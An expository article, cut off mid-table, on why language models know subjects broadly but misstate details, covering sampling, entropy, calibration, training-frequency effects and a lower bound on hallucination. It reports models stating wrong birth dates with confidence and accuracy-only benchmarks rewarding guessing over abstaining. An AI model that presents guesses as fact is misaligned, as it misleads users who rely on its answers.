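# The knowledge boundary in language models: why a model may know a subject broadly yet get its details wrong

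## What it means for a model to know a subject but not its details

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It learns many facts from the very large body of writing it is trained on. The knowledge boundary is the division between the facts a model can state correctly and the facts it cannot, under a stated test. This division can be hard to draw because an answer can be partly right. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) report that in December 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5, "When was Mark Bils born?" Bils is a macroeconomist at the University of Rochester who is not widely known. The answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so these three answers had the right year but the wrong day and month.

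A model with no information about Bils would seldom give three dates in the same year. If it picked at random among forty plausible birth years, three answers would share a year about once in 1,600 attempts. The three dates are examples chosen for print, so this estimate is rough. Still, the shared year fits Yona and colleagues' interpretation that the model had information about the year but not the day, and produced a full date anyway because it favours that format.

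*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, reports a similar failure in an open-source model newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Asked three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, although the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. Because these answers contain no year, they don't show whether the model knew even roughly when Kalai was born. Scoring answers at only one level of detail generally has this problem.

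### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes the simplest way of choosing the token, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one and so gives a question one fixed answer. Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Greedy decoding would have given the same date for Bils every time, and a reader would not have seen the others.

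A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has probability $p_i$, then at temperature *T* the draw uses

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing the month in a date and gives March a probability of 0.6 and May 0.4. It will choose March 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% of the time at temperature 0.1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use both settings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the higher one to see how far a model's answers vary and the lower one to get its single best answer. The model's knowledge is the same at both temperatures, but anyone who judged its certainty by counting disagreements among its answers would call it doubtful at 1 and nearly certain at 0.1.

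A model may also spread its probability over several continuations because more than one is reasonable. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, compare two openings. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has more or less one right continuation, so doubt there reflects missing knowledge. "Vänern is" could continue in many sensible ways, and even a model that knew everything would spread its probability among them. Birth dates are convenient for research partly because each person has only one, so answers that give different days can't all be right. But the same date can be written in different ways. "1 December 1958" and "December 1, 1958" are different strings of tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning before they measure disagreement.

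### Facts and levels of detail

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An example from Yona and colleagues is (Paris, capital of, France), and the fact that ChatGPT missed is (Mark Bils, date of birth, 1 December 1958). A model may know some triples about a subject and lack others, for instance that Bils is an economist but not where Bils studied. It may also know only a coarser version of a triple's object, such as the year of birth rather than the full date. Asking many questions about one person reveals missing triples, but detecting partial knowledge of a single triple requires scoring the same answer at more than one level of detail.

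Granularity is how specific an answer is. If the correct date is "1 December 1958", then "December 1958" and "1958" are also correct but less precise. Some question sets now include answers at several levels of granularity and give credit for each. But coarse answers are easier to guess, as Yona and colleagues concede. Someone who guesses that a person with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia has a fair chance of being right, but guessing the city is much harder. A correct coarse answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct fine one.

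A model that has learned the year but not the day can still output a full date, which will probably be wrong. A false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination. The model could instead abstain, or decline to answer, for example with "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, object that abstaining discards the model's partial knowledge. In their example, the birth dates sampled for Albert Einstein differ in day and month but all fall in 1879. The model could also hedge, which means adding a word such as "probably" to signal doubt. Ellinger and Groh prefer the answer "1879" to "Probably March 10, 1879", which still gives the full date and doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

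Models seem not to retreat to a more general answer in this way unless someone trains or prompts them to. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested Pythia, a family of small open models, on made-up names that almost never occur in its training text. The models still strongly preferred specific completions to general ones, even when a correct general one was available. So a full date in a model's output isn't evidence that the model learned that date.

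Researchers use terms in this area inconsistently, which makes studies harder to compare. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve "hallucination" for errors expressed without doubt. They found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences define it as a confident or plausible error. The meaning of "confabulation" is even less settled. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one draw to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for a confident error that no rephrasing of the question corrects. The three dates for Bils already count as confabulations in the first sense, but they would count in the second only if every rephrasing failed to correct them.

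### Where the boundary runs depends on the test

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Li and colleagues, gives the most formal definition. It starts from a piece of knowledge *k* and the set $Q_k$ of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. For a birth date, that means every way of asking for it. Researchers can try only a subset, $\hat{Q}_k$. The survey then draws three boundaries, each inside the next:

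- The outward boundary encloses what the model gets right on every question actually tried.
- The parametric boundary encloses what the model's parameters contain (the numbers that training adjusts), so that at least one question in $Q_k$ would bring it out.
- The universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can put into a question with an answer.

These boundaries divide knowledge into four types. The probability that the model gives the right answer *a* to question *q* is $P_\theta(a \mid q)$, and ε is a threshold.

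| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$ for every pair in $\hat{Q}_k$ |
| Prompt-sensitive known | some pair in $Q_k$ passes the threshold, but some pair in $\hat{Q}_k$ falls below it |
| Model-specific unknown | every pair in $Q_k$ falls below the threshold, though humans know the answer |
| Model-agnostic unknown | $Q_k$ is empty, because no human knows |

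The probability in these conditions can take any value between 0 and 1, and the boundary is sharp only because a researcher chooses a threshold, ε. The scheme also has no type for a half-known fact. It counts "Bils was born in 1958" and "Bils was born on 1 December 1958" as separate pieces of knowledge, and a model can have the first while the second is unknown or prompt-sensitive. Partial knowledge then appears only as a relation between two entries. In practice, nobody can show that a fact is unknown to a model, because that would require trying every question in $Q_k$.

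In practice, each study defines the boundary by the test it uses. The test that takes the least compute checks a single greedy answer. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, place a question inside the boundary if greedy decoding produces the right answer, and outside it otherwise. They chose this test because it is fast and reproducible, but they acknowledge that another decoding method might produce a better answer. Because the test has only two outcomes, it cannot detect a state between knowing and not knowing, even if the model has one.

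Repeated sampling can help separate facts a model knows reliably from those it gets right only some of the time. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) draw eight answers per question at temperature 0.7. They label a fact known if at least 75% of the answers are right (six of eight, if all are usable), weak if at least 25% are (two of eight), and unknown otherwise. When they drew fresh samples, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did.

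Part of this is due to sampling error. If a model gets a fact right on exactly a quarter of draws, eight draws will contain fewer than two right answers about 37% of the time, and the label will then drop to unknown although the model has not changed. Eight draws are too few to measure a middle state well, so this error is little evidence against the existence of one.

The most generous test counts knowledge as accessible if any prompt produces a correct answer. Kim and colleagues apply it by asking each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and decoding settings. Adding prompts can change a question's label from inaccessible to accessible but never the reverse, so they call the labels diagnostics rather than intrinsic properties of the model. In their data, the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases.

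A model can also get an exact date right by luck. If it has the right year and picks the day at random, it has about a one in three chance of hitting the true date at least once in 150 independent tries.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, guard against luck by requiring a majority. They draw eight responses to each question *q* and compute a grade

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

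where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. A model *encodes* a fact if $g(q)>0.5$ for at least one prompt that recreates the text around the fact in its source, such as a Wikipedia article that stops just before the date. It *knows* the fact only if $g(q)>0.5$ for all four ordinary questions about it, which vary the phrasing and the direction of asking. The same fact can pass the encoding test and fail the knowing test. Their grade leaves out responses that are right at a different level of detail. Such responses and ungradable ones together make up less than 5% of the total, so the averages hardly suffer, but an answer of "1958" to the question about Bils would count neither for the model nor against it.

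If ChatGPT had kept giving the wrong day for Bils's birthday under greedy decoding and across eight samples, the birthday would fall outside the boundary by both tests. It might still fall inside by the generous test, if prompting ChatGPT with the opening of a biography produced the right day. ChatGPT would probably have passed all three tests if the question had been only about the year.

### Ten sampled birth dates

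Entropy puts a number on how far sampled answers disagree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sets out the usual calculation. Draw *N* answers, list the distinct ones $v_1,\dots,v_K$, and take each one's share of the draws as its probability $P(v_k)$. The entropy is

$$U=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(v_k)\log P(v_k)$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they all differ. With ten answers, it cannot exceed $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, however little the model knows.

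Suppose a model gives ten dates for the birth of an invented painter, who was born on 14 June 1931. The table shows three ways those dates might be distributed.

| Ten sampled dates | Entropy by day | Entropy by year |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 June 1931 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ten different days, all in 1931 | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Ten different days in ten different years | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

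In the middle row, each full date has a share of one tenth, so the entropy by day is 3.32 bits. All ten dates are in 1931, so the entropy by year is zero. The bottom row looks like ignorance, but it has the same entropy by day as the middle row. A researcher who scored only full dates would therefore group a model that knows the year with a model that knows nothing. Scoring only the year would merge the middle row with the top one. Both columns are needed to identify a model that knows the year but not the day.

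The share of correct answers also fails to capture partial knowledge. *FAITH* (2026) classifies a model's state of knowledge by the share of correct samples and the samples' entropy, and treats a share of zero as a sign that the model lacks relevant knowledge. If the answers about Bils's birthday were scored by day, the model would appear to lack relevant knowledge, although every answer had the right year.

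Mixing levels of detail can also make compatible answers look inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. These don't conflict, but the grouping step separated them, so entropy rose and the method flagged a confabulation. The researchers acknowledge the error and say that the right grouping depends on context.

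Middle values of entropy can also arise at a single level of detail. If six of the ten answers gave 14 June 1931 and the other four gave four different days, entropy by day would be 1.77 bits, about halfway up the scale. This pattern describes a model that favours one day but sometimes gives others. A model that can recall the year but not the day would instead have low entropy by year and high entropy by day.

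### Confidence and being right

Confidence is how strongly a model favours an answer. Researchers measure it from token probabilities, agreement among samples, or the model's stated certainty. These measures can disagree, so a confidence figure means little without the procedure behind it. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from a very small model, Qwen 0.5B, on a multiple-choice question whose answer was B. The model wrote "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which would suggest complete certainty. Yet five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, with an entropy of 1.922 bits. The two figures are hard to reconcile if both describe the same choice under the same settings, because a token with nearly all the probability should be sampled nearly every time. Presumably the sampling settings or the preceding text differed.

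However confidence is measured, it can be compared with correctness in two ways. The first is calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, 60% of the answers given with confidence 0.6 are right. The second is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain why calibration is not enough. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for telling which answers were wrong.

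AUROC measures that second ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The same paper reports that published values on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining. At 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share became negligible only from about 0.95.

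Researchers also use AUROC to score probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One probe that Aijaz and colleagues built uses a single activation state of Llama-3.1-8B, taken before any answer appears, and separates known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.95. This score is high, but the comparison left out weakly known facts and counted facts as unknown only if none of the model's eight answers was correct. The probe could find these two extremes easy to separate whether or not there are degrees of knowledge between them.

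### Three claims about partial knowledge

Talk of partial knowledge tends to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Knowledge of a subject comes in degrees. A model can have some facts about a person, or a coarser version of one fact, and lack the detail.
2. Measured uncertainty takes middle values where knowledge is partial.
3. That uncertainty warns of a wrong detail, because wrong details come with more of it than right ones.

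A model can have partial knowledge without having an intermediate level of entropy. In the middle row for the invented painter, for example, the model knows the year but not the day. The entropy of its answers is at its maximum when they are grouped by day and zero when they are grouped by year. Averaging the columns would give 1.66 bits, but no set of answers the model gave has that entropy.

Middle values of uncertainty can reflect partial knowledge without showing which answers are wrong. Suppose a model knows the birth years of a hundred people but only partly knows their birthdays. For each person, six of ten samples agree on one day and the other four scatter, so entropy by day is 1.77 bits. If the favoured day is right for sixty people and wrong for forty, a confidence of 0.6 would be well calibrated. But entropy is the same for right and wrong birthdays, so the AUROC is 0.5. Real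 models can be more misleading still, because they give some false answers with full confidence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago leading a model to name Chicago as his birthplace.

A measure of uncertainty can also predict errors perfectly without taking any middle values. Suppose that whenever a model's ten dates agree, they are right, and that whenever it doesn't know the day, it gives ten different ones. Entropy by day is then always either 0 or 3.32 bits, and the AUROC is 1 because every wrong detail has the higher value. A high AUROC is therefore good evidence that a measure of uncertainty predicts errors, but hardly any evidence that the model's uncertainty has a middle level.

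## Theory: why details are learned worse than general facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. At each step, the model assigns a probability $p$ to the token that comes next, and its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. The model can reduce its loss on statements about people by learning patterns common to such statements, without learning anything about a particular person.

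Suppose a training text gives the nationality and date of birth of an invented economist, Ivan Petrov. From the name alone, a model might assign "Russian" a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.3 bits if that is correct. If Petrov's career fits forty birth years equally well, the loss on the year is 5.3 bits. If the text has already mentioned when he finished a doctorate, the range might shrink to five years and the loss to 2.3 bits. The loss on the day of the year is $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, and hardly anything else in a biography would reduce it.

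A model that links Russian-sounding names to Russia can use that link for thousands of people, including some who never appear in the training text. It may therefore correctly call Petrov Russian without having read about Petrov. Knowing Petrov's birthday, however, helps the model only with text that states it. To recall a million birthdays, a model has to store about 8.5 million bits. That is only about a megabyte, but the model can learn it only from sentences that give those birthdays.

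### Plausible answers come before individual facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) followed small models as they learned about invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. The researchers tested each model on sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so reciting a memorized sentence would not help. They compared its loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss possible for a model that has learned how common each answer is overall but nothing about individuals.

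The models learned in three stages. They reached the baseline very early, stayed there for a long time, and only then gradually began to connect people with their attributes. During the plateau, the models completed a sentence about someone's birthplace with a city, favouring common ones, but couldn't match cities to people. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes belong to that person.

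A model draws information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers also found that during the plateau, the models learned to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, they saved one model's attention patterns at several points in training and made a fresh model use them. The fresh model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first model's plateau.

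A model on the plateau can write a well-formed date of birth for anyone, though it hasn't learned anyone's actual date. This helps explain why an invented date reads as fluently as a real one. But the model has learned nothing about any individual, whereas ChatGPT seemed to have partial knowledge of Mark Bils. The experiment also can't show that models learn a person's nationality before their birthday, because Zucchet and colleagues made sure that no attribute could be inferred from another. It shows only that the models learned what kinds of answer were plausible before they learned any individual's facts.

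Real text mentions some people far more than others. When Zucchet and colleagues made their data uneven in this way, the plateau became shorter, seemingly because the models learned from the frequent names how to recall facts about people in general. After the plateau, however, the models learned about the rarely mentioned people more slowly.

In the same experiments, the models' uncertainty gave only partial warning of a wrong detail. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never seen, although their confidence was lower on average than for people in the training data. An ideal model would respond to an unfamiliar name by falling back on the baseline, spreading its probability over all plausible answers.

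Other work extends the idea of stages to larger models and natural text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in learning to compare two entities, and finds the same phases in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In its controlled experiments, the make-up of the training data determined which phases appeared and when. Comparing entities is a different task from recalling a date, so this supports learning in stages generally rather than the plateau in particular. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses models trained on web text from different years. Variation between years in the support for a correct answer predicted how much the models' preference for that answer grew late in training, even among questions of similar difficulty.

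### How many mentions a fact needs

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) is the classic study of how frequency in the training data affects what models learn. For each question in sets such as TriviaQA, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention the entities in both the question and its answer. Accuracy rose with this count in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the researchers report that the relationship is causal. They estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

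*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found a similar decline from popular to obscure entities in GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B. But even for the most popular group, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly. An entity's popularity is evidently a poor measure of how often texts state a particular fact about it. Thousands of documents may mention a politician without giving their birthday, so a model trained on those documents should know a good deal about the politician but not the date.

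*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues overstate exposure for this reason. To avoid the problem, the 2026 study planted invented facts in the training text a known number of times. In models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. For example, if going from 10 mentions to 100 added 15 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 would add about 15 more.

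A smooth curve like this doesn't prove that a model learns each fact gradually, because average accuracy would also rise smoothly if the model learned each fact suddenly but at different times. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that provides better evidence of gradual learning. Researchers inserted fictional facts at intervals during pretraining, and each exposure added some knowledge, which then decayed. If learning generally works this way, a model should hold facts at many strengths, with rarely mentioned details among the weakest.

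A model can recognize a weakly learned fact before it can reliably produce it. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 5% and divides the rest evenly among the other 364 days. It will produce the right day only about one time in twenty, yet it rates that day about nineteen times as likely as any other. Someone who asked it to choose between the right day and a random wrong one might conclude that it knew the birthday.

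Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) observed such a gap in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten paraphrases, and repeatedly tested whether the models could answer questions about the facts and judge proposed answers. Every model family learned to judge answers before it learned to produce them. At times, models judged answers well above chance while their accuracy in producing them was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini.

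Forgetting can reopen the gap between producing an answer and judging one. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When the researchers instead replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. Asking a model to confirm a detail is therefore a poor check if the detail has changed since some of the training text was written.

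These experiments add facts to models that are already trained, so pretraining might differ. To see whether larger models show the same pattern, the researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For older and less widely reported events, the models often could neither give the answer nor judge whether a proposed answer was correct. With more coverage they could judge answers, and with still more they could also give them. The index prices are the weakest evidence, because a model that knew only roughly where the index stood could reject a false price that was far enough off. That model would also have partial knowledge, but it would know an approximate price rather than faintly remember the exact one.

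### A lower limit on errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a lower limit on how often a base model will make errors about arbitrary facts. An arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, is one that can't be worked out from a rule or pattern if it is missing from the training text. A sum is not arbitrary, because it can be calculated.

The argument uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. If $N$ mentions of birthdays are put in random order, the last one introduces a new person only if that person appears only once in the whole set. Each mention is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one introduces a new person equals the share of mentions that are one-offs. The next mention from the same source has about the same chance of introducing a new person. If 20% of the mentions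 are one-offs, about 20% of further mentions should concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave.

The share of facts seen once therefore gives an estimate of the share never seen. A model with perfect memory would recall every fact it saw once, but it would have no information about the missing fifth. If it gave a birthday for one of those people, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365. A base model usually will give a date, because it imitates text in which a date follows "was born on".

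Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the result to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". This is the version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that appeared in *Nature*. Under their assumptions, with probability of at least 99%,

$$e\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $e$ is the model's error rate on questions that appear with the same frequencies as in training. The singleton rate, $s$, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if all the questions are about birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration.

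Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, there are 100 million training examples, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The second term is then 0.005 and the third 0.015, so the model must err on at least 18% of questions. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so under these assumptions the singleton rate nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be 0.90, making the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

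The proof rests on the idea that generating correct answers is at least as hard as judging them. It has the model judge an equal mix of true answers and random false ones, accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above $1/m$. The model would generate each false answer it accepts with at least that probability. It would seldom generate the true answers it rejects, and a calibrated model must put the missing probability on other low-rated answers, nearly all of which are false. The error rate in generating is therefore at least about twice the error rate in judging. If the training text doesn't indicate someone's birthday, the model can't judge a proposed date, so it can't reliably generate the right one either.

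Here, "calibrated" means that the model produces statements about as often as the training text would, rather than that its confidence matches its accuracy. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above the threshold and the total probability of those answers in the training text. If the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss, so pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero.

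In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested the relationship with simple models that predict each item in a film record from the one before it. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. False records rose only about half as fast as one-off facts, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

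Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut T5-Small's false statements by about 40%. They attribute this to the model producing well-learned facts more often; the repetition had not taught it any missing ones. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, though early repetition reduced them a little. The experiments support the direction of the theory, but its coefficients varied too much between models to predict an error rate.

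### What the bound implies about partial knowledge

Under the bound's assumptions, the theory predicts a sharp boundary, where an ideal model either knows a birthday exactly or knows nothing about it. If the training text gave the day, the model recalls it and its entropy over days is zero. If not, all days are equally likely and the entropy is 8.5 bits. In that case, asking only for the month would hardly help, because a guess would still be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

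A model can gain partial knowledge from cues that the theory assumes are absent. A person's career can help narrow down their birth year but not the day, so a model that used such cues well would have low entropy by year and high entropy by day. Together, the bound and the cues predict what Yona and colleagues saw in the answers about Mark Bils. Gradual learning also predicts that some birthdays are half learned, so that a model might give the right day a probability of 5% or 60%. Repeated sampling can distinguish the two accounts, because only gradual learning should often produce intermediate entropy by day.

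The bound also explains little about several common kinds of error. It assumes that answers are independent, but real facts are linked. For example, a reader who knows one twin's birthday can usually work out the other's. Links can also mislead, as when a model names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. His true birthplace surely appears many times in the training text, so counting facts that appear only once would not predict this error.

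Kalai and colleagues raise a similar difficulty themselves. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages, so few should occur only once in the training text. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may well be right, but it means that a model can get a detail wrong even when the training text states it often. Errors in the training text are another source of wrong details, but the bound leaves them out by assuming that every training statement is true.

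### Why a model guesses

Even if a base model is bound to make up some birthdays, later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

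The same scoring discourages general answers. If a test asks for Bils's date of birth and accepts only the full date, "1958" scores no better than "I don't know", while "22 March 1958" has a small chance of earning a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this with a student who writes "September 30" when they could honestly say only "Sometime in autumn".

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score from answering is

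$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is above zero only if $p>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $L/(1+L)=t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint mistakenly prints 2). Answering gains a model 0.2 points on average if it is 80% confident and loses it 0.2 if it is 70% confident. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score. Under this rule, a model that knows the year but gives its most frequent answer for the day six times out of ten should not state the day.

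Kalai and colleagues illustrate the incentive with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns here show the models' results with a penalty applied after the test.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

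On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and its accuracy rose by about six percentage points to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its extra answers covered about 60% of the questions, and only around one in ten was right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

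When the question stated the penalty, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

This shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing they cause. Srinivas and colleagues found that Pythia models prefer specific completions to general ones, even though these are base models that nobody had tuned to do well on such tests. Imitating text that gives full dates is probably enough to make a model start guessing specifics, and the way tests are scored then gives developers little reason to correct this.

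### Whether such errors are inevitable

Kalai and Vempala hold that hallucination can be avoided, despite the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their bound applies to models that closely imitate their training text, and later training can reduce errors by making that imitation less close. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's special sense because it doesn't write like its training text.

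But giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the original framework's main assumptions, a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones. More data alone doesn't fix this as long as the model keeps going beyond that data. Their result also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for their nationalities. A model that never went beyond its training text would avoid inventing Petrov's birthday, but it also couldn't infer that Petrov was probably Russian.

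In its plain-language account of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. It argues that hallucinations are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The argument is sound, but abstaining prevents only the errors the model is uncertain about. Zucchet and colleagues found that models make confident errors about unfamiliar people, and a model may make an error like the one about Obama's birthplace with no uncertainty at all.

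Abstaining also discards partial knowledge, such as Bils's birth year, a drawback that Ellinger and Groh point out. Kalai and colleagues sort responses only into correct, incorrect and abstaining, a scheme they call deliberately simple. They object to tests that give an answer no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail.

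## Evidence from asking the same question many times

If models learn many birthdays only partly, they should often give the right date for the same person on some attempts and a wrong date on others. Researchers test for this by asking a question repeatedly, grading each answer and labeling the fact by the share of correct answers.

### Four labels for a fact

The best-known labels of this kind, called SliCK, come from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, questions about people, places and organisations. They put each question in ten prompts, each opening with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. This gave 160 sampled answers per fact and 10 greedy answers, which can differ only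 because the worked examples do.

| Label | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District, in Belize, was classed as MaybeKnown because some greedy answers correctly gave Punta Gorda and others gave Belmopan, the national capital. The occupation of the journalist Scott McGrew was classed as WeaklyKnown because "Journalist" appeared only in sampling, while the greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor".

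A fact counts as Unknown only if the model answers incorrectly all 170 times, which is a strict test. If a model gave the right answer on 1% of draws, 160 independent draws would include at least one correct answer 80% of the time. But 160 draws also give a model many chances to guess correctly. A model that knew nothing about McGrew except that the name belonged to someone in public life would probably answer "Journalist" now and then, so a WeaklyKnown label is poor evidence that a model has learned anything about the person.

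Other researchers define these categories differently. *UALIGN* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as known if at least one of ten sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 20% of draws, whatever the prompt, but never under greedy decoding. *UALIGN* would classify the fact as known 89% of the time, and SliCK would almost certainly classify it as WeaklyKnown. Aijaz and colleagues' thresholds would classify it as weak or unknown with about equal probability.

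### Training on each category

Gekhman and colleagues devised the labels to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned each copy of the model on facts from one category and tested it on other facts from all four. They measured each copy's accuracy on this test twice, once when its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked and again after 50 passes through the training facts.

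| Training facts | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts after 50 passes |
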